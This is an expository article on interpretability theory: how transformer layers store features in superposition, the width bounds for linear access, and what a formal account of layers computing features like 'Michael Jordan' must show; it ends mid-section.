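# How the layers of a language model can build on each other's linear representations, and what a formal account must show

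## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and predicts how it continues. It processes the text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers often find that a property of the text, such as "is a question", corresponds to a direction in the activations. This means that a weighted sum of the activations, with the same weights for every text, is high when the text has the property and low when it doesn't. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store properties this way in general. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

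Much of that work looks at one layer at a time, which leaves open what the next layer does with properties if they are stored as directions. It must do more than read them out, because to predict "basketball" from the words "Michael" and "Jordan", the model has to arrive at a property that neither word has by itself.

The question belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) calls a system legible to the extent that people can understand how it represents concepts internally. A list of the concepts a model stores provides part of that understanding, but it leaves out how the model derives some of those concepts from others.

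### One sentence in a transformer

A competent language model continues the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". (Işık (2026) works through an example with the same two names in the lecture slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*.) A transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, cuts the text into tokens and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers at each token's position. If each word is one token, this text has six positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at a position the residual stream. It begins as a fixed vector for the token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and writes its output by adding the result of another linear map to the stream. The stream itself does no processing.

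At the second position, the stream starts with only the word "Jordan", which could be a country, a river or a surname. Two kinds of component can narrow down the meaning.

An attention head moves information between positions. It scores the current position against itself and each earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one (the attention pattern), and adds a linearly transformed mix of their streams, in those proportions, to the current stream. If a head at "Jordan" puts nearly all its weight on the position just before, the stream at "Jordan" then also carries the information that the previous word is "Michael".

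A feed-forward layer works at each position separately. It applies a linear map, then a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, then a second linear map. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. The nonlinear function in most of the theory is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Write $z_1$ for "the previous word is Michael" and $z_2$ for "this word is Jordan", each 1 if true and 0 if false, and consider a single neuron:

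$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2-1)$$

This neuron equals 1 at the end of "Michael Jordan" and 0 at the end of "Michael Phelps" and "River Jordan". Where neither name occurs, the sum is −1, so ReLU sets the neuron to 0. When the neuron is nonzero, the second linear map can add a fixed vector representing the player or basketball to the stream. A later attention head can then copy that vector to the final "of", where the model makes its prediction.

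This is a simplification. A trained model may well spread each step over many neurons and several layers, and a theory would have to cover that case too.

### Features, directions and probes

A feature is a property of the input text with a numerical value for each input. Let $m$ be the number of features, $z=(z_1,\dots,z_m)$ their values on some input, each between −1 and 1, and $k$ the largest number of them that are nonzero at once. The width of the activation vector is $d$. With these letters Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the claim that the activation vector $f$ is a sum of one fixed vector per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value:

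$$f = Az = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m$$

The column $a_i$ of the matrix $A$ is the representation vector of feature $i$, the direction along which the layer writes it. Linear access is the claim that a linear map can get the values back. There must be a matrix $B$, whose columns $b_i$ are the probe vectors, such that $B^\top Az \approx z$, or more exactly

$$\lVert B^\top Az - z\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } z \text{ with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

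In words, no feature's reading is off by $\varepsilon$ or more on any allowed input, and the same $B$ has to serve for all of them. (Other definitions exist, and they don't all behave well when layers follow one another.) Writing out one reading makes the source of the error visible:

$$b_i^\top f = z_i\,(b_i^\top a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(b_i^\top a_j)$$

The first term is the signal if $b_i^\top a_i$ is close to 1. The sum is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other active features.

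With no more features than dimensions, all the representation vectors can be perpendicular, and the interference can vanish. With more features than dimensions, some of the vectors have to overlap, and storing features this way is called superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three unit vectors lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so $m=3$, $d=2$, and any two have an inner product of −½. If one feature is 1 and the others are 0, reading all three along their own directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU would recover the correct values by setting the negative readings to 0. But if all three features are 1, the vectors cancel, so the activation is the same as when all three are 0, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

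So superposition depends on few features being active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime of interest as $k \ll d \ll m$, with far fewer active features ($k$) than neurons ($d$) and far fewer neurons than features ($m$).

For a trained model, $A$ and $B$ are not known in advance. Researchers collect activations on many texts, label each text with the value of some feature, and fit the vector $b_i$, called a linear probe, to the labels. How well the probe works can depend on how the researcher describes the feature. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether it held "my" piece or "your" piece, from the standpoint of the player to move, reached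 99% at the fourth layer. Both descriptions carry much the same information about the board, but only the second corresponded to a direction in the model's activations.

A successful probe is also weaker evidence of a linear representation than it looks. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden variables through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. The trained models they tested were vision models, but the argument isn't specific to vision. With enough random nonlinear functions of the input, some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth target.

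### Why stacked linear layers gain nothing

Suppose every layer in the stack were linear. Then the second layer applied to the output of the first would be

$$W_2(W_1 f) = (W_2W_1)f,$$

which is one linear map with the matrix $W_2W_1$. Adding outputs to a residual stream doesn't change this. Two layers that each add their output give $(I+W_2)(I+W_1)f$, again a single matrix times $f$. GPT-3 has 96 layers; a purely linear network of that depth could do nothing that one layer of full width couldn't. Constant terms don't help either, since they too merge into one constant. Elhage and colleagues turn the same fact into a tool. They multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one and get "virtual weights", which show how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

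A linear layer $W$ maps $Az$ to $(WA)z$. This changes each feature's representation vector from $a_i$ to $Wa_i$ but leaves the feature values in $z$ unchanged. The layer can rotate, rescale, merge or erase features, but each of its outputs is a fixed weighted sum of the old values.

"Michael Jordan" is not a weighted sum of "Michael" and "Jordan", and one can say by how much it fails. Let $g$ be any linear readout, with a constant term allowed, that ought to return 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Contributions to a linear readout add up, so

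$$g(\text{neither}) + g(\text{both}) = g(\text{Michael only}) + g(\text{Jordan only}).$$

The correct values would make the left side 1 and the right side 0. The sizes of the four readings' errors must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one reading is wrong by ¼ or more. The best linear readout, $(z_1+z_2)/2-\tfrac14$, is wrong by exactly ¼ on all four inputs. The lower bound of ¼ holds for any $A$, because a linear readout of $Az$ is also a linear readout of $z$. The ReLU neuron above has no error on these inputs.

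A yes/no linear probe can detect "Michael Jordan" perfectly in a layer that has stored only the two words. The best linear readout gives ¾ when both words are present and at most ¼ otherwise, so a cutoff at ½ classifies every case correctly. Distinguishing a computed feature from the two stored words here requires a stricter test, which is whether the readout is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the correct value.

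Any gain from depth therefore has to come from a nonlinear step. The ReLU in the feed-forward layer is the obvious one. Attention is the other, though only in part. With $P_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j P_{ij}\,W_OW_V f_j,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices with which the head reads and writes. If the weights $P_{ij}$ were the same for every text, this would be linear in the activations, and a stack of such heads would collapse just as before. They aren't the same for every text. The head computes them from the scores $f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are two more matrices, and each score is a sum of products, with one feature value from position $i$ and one from position $j$ in each product.

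That this nonlinearity is worth something without any ReLU is more than a theoretical point. Elhage and colleagues trained small transformers that had attention and no feed-forward layers, and the heads that explained how these models learn from context developed only in models with at least two attention layers. (Strictly speaking there is one more nonlinear step, since transformers also normalize the stream before a layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a rescaling that varies with the input and fold the rest into the neighboring weights.)

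### Too few neurons to read every feature

Garg and colleagues proved that, for fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon$, the number of features with both linear representation and linear access can grow exponentially with $d$. But they point out that a next layer with $d_2$ neurons begins by computing $d_2$ weighted sums of the activations, which are equivalent to only $d_2$ linear probes. If each neuron read out one feature, the layer would miss nearly all of the stored features. They take this as a sign that a layer does more than extract individual features, and they leave open how several layers work together.

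A feed-forward layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If the stream has $d=10{,}000$ dimensions and holds a million features, which are made-up but plausible numbers, the layer has 40,000 neurons, and one neuron per feature covers 4% of the features. One neuron per pair of features would cover a far smaller share, because a million features form about 500 billion pairs.

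The remark is only a suggestion, because a layer doesn't have to read every feature. Features it doesn't read stay in the residual stream, where a later layer can read them. Fifty layers of the size just described have two million neurons in total, enough to give each of the million features its own neuron. So the counting argument is weak when $m$ is a modest multiple of $d$. It is strong only if models come near the exponential capacity that the theorem allows, or if single layers act on more features than they have neurons.

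A layer can spread each new feature over many neurons, with each neuron reading a sum of many probe vectors, instead of using one neuron per feature. Researchers call this computation in superposition when the layer produces more new features than it has neurons.

### What a formal account must show

Shi and colleagues say a general account of such computation must settle three questions: how the required width grows with the functions computed, whether the outputs can stay compressed and support repeated composition, and which training objectives produce the circuits. Splitting these questions up and adding attention and lower bounds gives six requirements.

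1. The outputs take the same form as the inputs. If a layer receives $Az$, it should produce some $A'z'$ that is again sparse and linearly accessible, so that the same theorem applies to the layer after it. Sparsity is easy to lose here. Ten active features form 45 active pairs, and those form 990 pairs of pairs, so a layer that wrote down every conjunction would soon have nothing sparse to pass on.

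2. The layer computes new features and doesn't merely carry old ones. A reasonable test is whether a linear probe could already have read the feature from the layer's input with the same $\varepsilon$. For "Michael Jordan" it couldn't, for any $\varepsilon$ below ¼.

3. Error stays bounded over depth. The neuron in the example adds two readings, each off by up to $\varepsilon$, so its output can be off by $2\varepsilon$. If every layer doubled the error, a starting error of 0.01 would exceed 1 after seven layers, which is more than the difference between a feature's presence and its absence.

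4. Someone has counted the costs and matched them with lower bounds. The costs include neurons, parameters, heads and numerical precision. A construction shows that a certain budget is enough, and without a lower bound it remains possible that a trained network does the same job by quite different and much cheaper means.

5. The account covers movement between positions. No feed-forward layer could have combined "Michael" with "Jordan" before an attention head had brought them to the same place, and a head has its own limits on how much it can copy and from where.

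6. Trained networks work this way. A proof that suitable weights exist gives no guarantee that training finds them, and a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses what the probe reads. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels. Being able to read it from the activations is near the bottom. Higher up comes changing the feature inside the model and seeing the behavior change through the claimed pathway, and at the top is an account that correctly predicts the effects of changes it was never fitted to.

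## How much one layer stores and how much the next can read

A layer needs many directions that barely overlap to hold more features than it has dimensions. Garg and colleagues generate these directions randomly by setting each entry of the matrix $A$ to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ with equal probability. They read each feature along the same direction that writes it, so $B=A$.

Every column of $A$ then has length exactly 1. The inner product of two different columns is an average of $d$ random signs,

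$$a_i^\top a_j=\frac1d\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}X_\ell,\qquad X_\ell=\pm1,$$

and is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent terms strays from its mean, makes larger overlaps exponentially rare:

$$\Pr\big[\,|a_i^\top a_j|\ge\mu\,\big]\le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs of features, so the chance that even one pair overlaps by $\mu$ or more is at most $m^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $d$ gives

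$$d=\frac{2}{\mu^2}\,(2\ln m-\ln\delta).$$

Now suppose the draw succeeded. At most $k$ features are active, none with a value above 1 in size, so the interference in any reading stays below $k\mu$. With $\mu=\varepsilon/k$ it stays below $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input, and the width becomes

$$d=O\!\left(\frac{k^2\log m}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so capacity can grow exponentially with width. The $k$ is squared because doubling it requires halving the overlaps, which takes four times as many dimensions.

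If $k=5$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, then $\mu=0.1$. An error below 0.5 is just small enough to tell a feature with value 1 from an absent one, using a cutoff at one half. A million features then require $d\approx 6{,}450$, and a billion require $d\approx 9{,}210$, which is only about 2,760 more dimensions for a thousand times as many features.

The number of dimensions needed is much more sensitive to the other two quantities, $\varepsilon$ and the number of active features $k$. A billion features need about 230,000 dimensions at $k=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and about 377,000 at $k=32$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The exponential growth also helps only when there are many features. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, giving each feature its own dimension takes fewer dimensions until there are about 4,300 features for $k=5$, or about 240,000 for $k=32$. For a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions with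 32 active features, this construction therefore guarantees no more features than perpendicular directions would.

### Writing along one direction and reading along another

The definition of linear access doesn't require $B=A$. Interference depends on the products $b_i^\top a_j$, not on the overlap between $a_i$ and $a_j$.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the features' representation vectors are $a_{\text{cat}}=(1,0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}}=(1,1)$, which are only 45° apart. The probes $b_{\text{cat}}=(1,-1)$ and $b_{\text{happy}}=(0,1)$ still read both features without error, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector.

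The two kinds of vector can drift much further apart than that. Start from nearly perpendicular vectors $c_i$, add one shared vector to every representation vector, and add a different shared vector to every probe:

$$a_i=c_i+\lambda a^*,\qquad b_i=c_i+\lambda b^*.$$

If $a^*$ and $b^*$ each have their own spare dimension, then $b_i^\top a_j=c_i^\top c_j$ and every reading stays the same. Garg and colleagues instead draw $a^*$ and $b^*$ at random along with the other vectors, which increases the required width by a constant factor. With $\lambda=3$, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two probes, but a feature's own representation vector and probe have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

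These vectors have length about $\sqrt{10}$ instead of 1, and limiting their length limits the effect. If no vector is longer than $\gamma$, the cosine similarity between $a_i$ and $b_i$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. With $\gamma=1$ and a small $\varepsilon$, $a_i$ and $b_i$ point in nearly the same direction, and different features become nearly perpendicular.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few learned directions at a time. Its encoder and decoder weights for the same feature often differ, and people have disagreed about which is the true feature direction. On this account, the decoder holds the representation vector and the encoder holds the probe vector, so both answers can be right. Two similar decoder vectors are weak evidence that the features interfere, because interference depends on $b_i^\top a_j$.

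### Why the cost grows with the square of k

Could a clever choice of separate probes avoid the $k^2$? Part of the answer is a simple floor on interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, scale every probe so that $b_i^\top a_i=1$. The average squared interference term is then at least

$$\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}\approx\frac1d \quad\text{when } m\gg d,$$

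whatever $A$ and $B$ are. Random directions already sit almost exactly on this floor. Trained ones do slightly worse. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from a trained model's feed-forward layers, and found all of them above the floor, by 0.6% to 20%. They also computed how many features can be active before some feature is beyond the reach of every linear readout, even one with a constant term. The trained matrices got there with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random matrices of the same shape. So for worst-case reading, random directions are a slightly flattering stand-in for learned ones.

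An average can't settle the matter, though, because what ruins a reading is many interference terms piling up on one probe. Garg and colleagues prove that this must happen unless

$$d=\Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac mk\right),$$

where the subscript means that the hidden constant depends on $\varepsilon$. Their proof starts from a theorem about matrices that resemble the identity. As Alon shows in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, an $n\times n$ matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most $\mu$ in size has rank at least

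$$\frac{c\,\log n}{\mu^2\log(1/\mu)}$$

for some constant $c$, provided $1/\sqrt n\le\mu<1/2$.

The argument for this is short. Suppose the matrix is symmetric with rank $d$. Its eigenvalues add up to $n$ and at most $d$ of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/d$. But the squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of the entries, which is at most $n+n^2\mu^2$. Hence $d\ge n/(1+n\mu^2)$. This bound stalls at $1/\mu^2$ however large $n$ gets, so Alon raises every entry to a power $p$. The ones stay ones and the small entries shrink to $\mu^p$, while the rank rises to at most $\binom{d+p-1}{p}$, since products of $p$ basis rows span the new rows. Once $\mu^p$ is below $1/\sqrt n$, the stalled bound comes back to life and forces the new matrix to have rank above $n/2$. The old rank $d$ must then have been large enough to allow that, which brings in the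 factor $\log n$. (The full proof applies this to a block of suitable size.)

We use the matrix $B^\top A$, which has $m$ rows but rank at most $d$. We rescale its rows to put ones on the diagonal and take $\mu$ to be about $\varepsilon/k$. If $d$ is below the claimed bound, some off-diagonal entry must exceed $\varepsilon/k$. But one active feature that adds $\varepsilon/k$ to another's reading is well within the tolerance, so a contradiction needs $k$ such features shifting the same reading in the same direction.

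Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of $r=m/(4k+1)$ features. The block of $B^\top A$ for such a group has rank at most $d$, and $\log r$ is only slightly smaller than $\log m$. Every group of that size must therefore contain a pair in which one feature's probe picks up more than $\varepsilon/k$ from the other.

Now draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between the two features of each such pair. Every group of $r$ points contains a line. Turán's theorem, a classical result on graphs, says how many lines this forces, namely at least

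$$\frac{m^2}{2r}-\frac m2.$$

That is an average of $\tfrac{m}{2r}-\tfrac12=2k$ lines for each of the $m$ probes. Some probe therefore receives a contribution larger than $\varepsilon/k$ in absolute value from each of at least $2k$ other features, and at least $k$ of those contributions have the same sign. An input with exactly $k$ of these same-sign features active, each at value 1, gives the probe a reading above $\varepsilon$ in absolute value when the correct value is 0.

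The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about $\log k$, apart from constants. Because the lower bound has an unspecified constant, it doesn't show that 9,210 dimensions is close to the minimum for a billion features. Shi and colleagues state the lower bound for a fixed $\varepsilon$ below ½, a large $m$, and a $k$ that grows no faster than $\log m$.

### What a nonlinear decoder saves

There are about $8\times10^{42}$ ways to choose five active features from a billion. Recording which combination has occurred takes 143 bits, and 9,210 activations seem like far more than necessary to store them.

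Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, confirms that they are. For a suitable $A$,

$$d=O\!\left(k\log\frac mk\right)$$

dimensions are enough to recover every $k$-sparse $z$ exactly. The decoder, called basis pursuit, considers all vectors $z'$ with $Az'=f$ and picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. Random matrices are suitable with high probability. The property they need, restricted isometry, is roughly that $A$ nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector.

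The saving comes from decoding all the features together. A linear probe for "cat" can't use information about whether "happy" is active, but a nonlinear decoder can work out that "happy" is active and correct for its effect on the reading for "cat". Orthogonal matching pursuit, another decoder for the same problem, does this explicitly. It finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts the contributions of all the features found so far, and takes new readings from what is left.

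There is a little evidence that trained models hold information that a single linear reading loses. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, trained several sparse autoencoders on one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, each using at most 32 active features. Replacing the real activations with an ordinary one-step autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. With 32 steps of matching pursuit, the loss rose by only 0.041. But with 16 steps of another iterative method, it rose by 0.132, more than with the one-step version. So the gain depends on the decoder. Vompa suggests that matching pursuit's greedy subtraction suits language models because a few of their features have very large values.

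### A bias and a ReLU don't remove the square

A neuron adds a constant, called a bias, to the output of a linear probe and then applies a nonlinear function. One might hope that these two steps remove enough interference to reduce the requirement to $k$.

Nonlinear readouts recover some features more accurately than linear ones. Shi and colleagues give the example of two yes/no features stored in a single dimension as $f=z_1-z_2$. If only the second is active, then $f=-1$. A linear readout that estimates $z_1$ as $f$ is off by 1, whereas $\mathrm{ReLU}(f)$ correctly gives 0. As both features become rare, the fraction of the variance in $z_1$ that the ReLU leaves unexplained goes to zero, while for the best linear readout it stays at one half.

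For the yes/no question, however, the ReLU adds nothing here, because "is $f$ above ½?" gives the same answers. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let the features be 0 or 1, and require only that each probe's reading lie above some cutoff $t_i$ exactly when feature $i$ is present, on every input with at most $k$ active features. For $k<\sqrt m$, this much weaker demand still needs

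$$d=\Omega\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk\right).$$

The proof is nearly the same as before. We scale each probe to read 1 when only its own feature is active, which puts the cutoff below 1. If $d$ is too small, the probe for some feature $i$ picks up more than $1/k$ in magnitude from each of $k$ other features, all with the same sign. If these contributions are positive, activating the $k$ features without feature $i$ gives a reading above 1, which is a false alarm. Garg and colleagues write out only this case. If the contributions are negative, we replace $1/k$ with $1/(k-1)$, which doesn't change the growth rate. Activating feature $i$ along with $k-1$ of the interfering features then gives a reading below 0. The empty input reads exactly 0 and has to count as "absent", so a reading below 0 does too, and the probe misses feature $i$.

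Suppose a neuron's output $\sigma(w_i^\top f+\beta_i)$ is positive exactly when feature $i$ is present, where $\beta_i$ is the bias and $\sigma$ is an increasing function such as ReLU. An increasing function can map different values to the same output, but it can't reverse their order. So $w_i^\top f$ must already be larger for every input with the feature than for any input without it, which makes $w_i$ a successful linear probe for the feature.

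The theorem covers a decoder made of a single neuron. It doesn't cover a two-layer decoder, which Garg and colleagues identify as future work.

### What linear access is good for

A layer that relied on compressed sensing could be much narrower, but the next layer would then have to run the decoder, which one linear map and a ReLU cannot do. Basis pursuit solves an optimization problem for each input, and matching pursuit takes about one step per active feature. Transformers can carry out some iterative decoding methods, as Vompa notes, but each step uses depth that the model could have used for something else. The decoder also outputs $m$ values, and no layer has a billion neurons to hold them.

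With linear access, a neuron with input weights $b_i$ receives $z_i$ to within $\varepsilon$ in a single step, whichever other features are active. A neuron with input weights $\sum_i w_ib_i$ receives the combination $\sum_i w_iz_i$ with an error below $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. This is the kind of input that the "Michael Jordan" neuron needed. Small disturbances in the activations cause proportionally small errors in the reading, whereas in a compact code that stored the active features as a list of index numbers, one wrong digit could replace a feature with an unrelated one.

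The extra width therefore lets the next layer use the features immediately, but it doesn't provide a neuron for each one. At $d=9{,}210$, a feed-forward layer of the usual size has $4d\approx36{,}800$ neurons, or one per 27,000 features. A single layer therefore can't have one neuron per feature, and a model of this width would need 27,000 such layers to have enough neurons.

Despite this gap, the layer can pass on all the information in its input. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)=u$, a pair of neurons can pass one weighted sum along unchanged. Half of the layer's neurons (18,420) are therefore enough to reproduce the whole activation vector, including all billion features. The layer can't apply a separate nonlinear step to each feature, but it may not need to, since it can read mixtures of features and leave other features to later layers. The theorem also gives only a capacity,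 so it doesn't establish whether any real model stores a billion features.

Mixtures have limits of their own. Suppose a neuron simply adds up the probes of 27,000 features stored along random directions. With five active features elsewhere, the interference in its reading is typically about $\sqrt{27{,}000\times5/9{,}210}\approx3.8$, against a signal of 1. Dividing the features evenly among the neurons therefore fails, and a layer has to use much smaller mixtures or leave most features alone. (There are also limits on how many new features a layer can compute, as opposed to store.)

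### Allowing rare failures

All the widths so far come from a demand that no combination of $k$ active features ever cause an error of $\varepsilon$. Vompa drops that demand. Fix one set of active features, draw the directions at random, and ask only that all $m$ readings be accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$. Without noise in the activations,

$$d\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

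is enough, so the cost grows with $k$ and no longer with $k^2$.

In the worst case, $k$ interference terms of size $\mu$ add up to $k\mu$, but if their signs are random and independent, they mostly cancel and their sum is typically about $\sqrt k\,\mu$. Each term is about $1/\sqrt d$, so the interference is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, and keeping it below $\varepsilon$ requires a width proportional to $k/\varepsilon^2$. An additional factor of $\log m$ in the width keeps the interference below $\varepsilon$ in all $m$ readings with high probability.

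The table gives the widths that both formulas call for, with $\delta=0.01$ throughout. They are sufficient widths, and smaller ones may work.

| Active features $k$ | Error $\varepsilon$ | Features $m$ | Width for every input | Width for one fixed set, 99% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 million | 6,450 | 765 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 billion | 9,210 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 billion | 230,000 | 26,000 |
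| 32 | 0.5 | 1 million | 264,000 | 4,890 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 1 billion | 377,000 | 6,660 |

With 32 active features, the difference determines whether the required width looks out of reach or ordinary. At $k=5$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a billion features, lowering the failure probability $\delta$ from one in a hundred to one in a trillion raises the width only from 1,040 to about 1,960. High reliability therefore needs relatively little extra width, and the square comes from allowing no exceptions at all.

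The same split appears in group testing, the problem of finding $k$ infected samples among $m$, where $k$ is small, by testing pooled samples. *Group Testing* (2019) describes a design that never errs and needs on the order of $k^2\log m$ tests. When $k$ grows as a power of $m$, zero error requires more than order $k\log(m/k)$ tests, and allowing a small chance of error greatly reduces the number needed. Zero error means that the design must work even if an adversary sees it and then picks the infected samples to defeat it.

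The probability in Vompa's theorem is over fresh random directions for one set of features, but a trained network uses one set of directions for many sets of features. Averaging over the sets closes part of this gap, provided the sets don't depend on the directions. If each set fails in at most 1% of draws, then at least 90% of draws fail on at most 10% of the sets. With $\delta$ at one in a trillion, all but one in a million draws fail on at most a millionth of the sets.

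*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves a theorem for directions fixed from the start. If the directions are evenly spread and their largest overlap is well below $1/\log m$, a readout with a bias and a ReLU correctly recovers yes/no features, with high probability, from random active sets of size up to order $d/\log m$. The paper's guarantee for every active set holds only up to size about $\sqrt d$.

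One of the paper's examples, small enough to check by hand, has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with an overlap of exactly $+\tfrac17$ or $-\tfrac17$ between any two. Suppose six features are active. The readout for an absent feature is at most $\tfrac67$, so a bias of $-\tfrac67$ followed by a ReLU always sets it to zero. The readout for an active feature is 1 plus five terms of $\pm\tfrac17$, so it stays positive after the bias if more of those terms are positive than negative. The paper shows a set of six in which this holds for every feature. But biases that work for every set of active features exist only when at most three are active.

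It is an open question whether real text resembles a random draw. Features in language occur together in patterns, and training shapes their directions around those patterns. This could keep features that often occur together from interfering, but it could also leave unusual combinations open to interference. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", where the usual support between "Christmas" and "December" is missing. Vompa also calls the connection between these guarantees and real language models speculative.

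If only typical inputs matter, the next layer has even fewer neurons. At 1,040 dimensions, a layer four times as wide has about 4,160 neurons for a billion features, or one neuron for every 240,000 features.

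## Choosing a definition of linear representation that survives the next layer

Garg and colleagues define linear access as requiring a probe that recovers each feature's value to within $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input. Researchers often use a weaker requirement, which may be enough if the only question is what a layer stores, but can fail once the next layer has to compute with the stored features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) compares three definitions on this point, for features whose values are 0 or 1.

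The weakest definition only asks that some hyperplane separate the inputs with feature $i$ from the inputs without it. There must be a vector $b_i$ such that

$$b_i^\top f(x) < b_i^\top f(x')\quad\text{whenever } z_i(x)=0 \text{ and } z_i(x')=1.$$

The second definition is linear access for yes/no features, except that Hänni and colleagues let the probe add a constant:

$$|b_i^\top f(x)-z_i(x)|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ and every feature } i.$$

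The third definition, which they take from earlier work on toy models and sparse autoencoders, puts a ReLU after the probes and averages the error over inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert z(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(B^\top f(x))\rVert_2<\varepsilon.$$

A layer with a single activation is enough to show how these differ. A probe on such a layer can only rescale and shift the activation. Each row of the table describes one feature and gives the best result any such probe can achieve. All inputs in a row are equally likely.

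| Activation without the feature | Activation with the feature | Separable? | Smallest error bound for every input | Smallest average error through a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.05 | yes | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.49 | 0.51, 1 | yes | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| −3, −1, 0 | 1, 1 | yes | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0 on 499 inputs, 1 on one input | 1 on 500 inputs | no | 0.5 | 0.001 |

A probe that always returns ½ has an error of ½, so the second feature is barely readable even though a hyperplane separates it perfectly. In the third row, large negative readings are hidden because the ReLU sets them to zero. The average in the last row hides an input on which the readout is completely wrong.

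### Two separable features with an inseparable AND

Hänni and colleagues state that two features can be separable while no feed-forward layer, however wide, makes their AND or their OR separable. In their example, the activations are two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that take every value between −1 and 1, and the features are "$x_1>0$" and "$x_2>0$". They argue in a proof sketch that the AND has to change abruptly between neighboring points, whereas the output of a feed-forward layer can change only at a limited rate.

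The example doesn't work, because separability doesn't require an abrupt change. Three neurons compute the smaller of the two coordinates,

$$\min(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

and this is positive exactly when both coordinates are. So a layer can make this AND separable.

The theorem does hold if we change the second feature to "$x_2\ge0$" and leave the first as it was. Suppose $g$ is a linear readout of the layer's output that separates the AND. Then there is a cutoff $t$ with $g\le t$ wherever the AND is false and $g\ge t$ wherever it is true. At $(1,0)$ the AND is true, but it is false immediately below, so by continuity $g(1,0)=t$. At $(0,1)$ the AND is false, but it is true immediately to the right, so $g(0,1)=t$ as well. The readout therefore gives the same value on a true case and a false one, which the definition forbids. The same argument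 works for the OR. Because the argument uses only the continuity of $g$, it still holds with more layers.

This relies on having infinitely many inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary. A model with a limited context window has only finitely many possible inputs, and a wide enough layer can fit any labels on finitely many distinct points. In practice, then, a layer can still compute the AND when the margin is thin, but it has to amplify small differences, and it amplifies interference along with them. If two inputs have readings of 0.49 and 0.51, and a new feature should be 0 on one and 1 on the other, the layer has to multiply the difference by 50. A disturbance of 0.01 in the input then becomes an error of 0.5 in the output.

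### What the margin makes possible

Under the second definition with $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, every reading is above $1-\varepsilon$ when the feature is present and below $\varepsilon$ when it is absent. Hänni and colleagues use this gap to show that the AND and the OR of two such features can again be read after a layer with two neurons, with a new error $\varepsilon'$.

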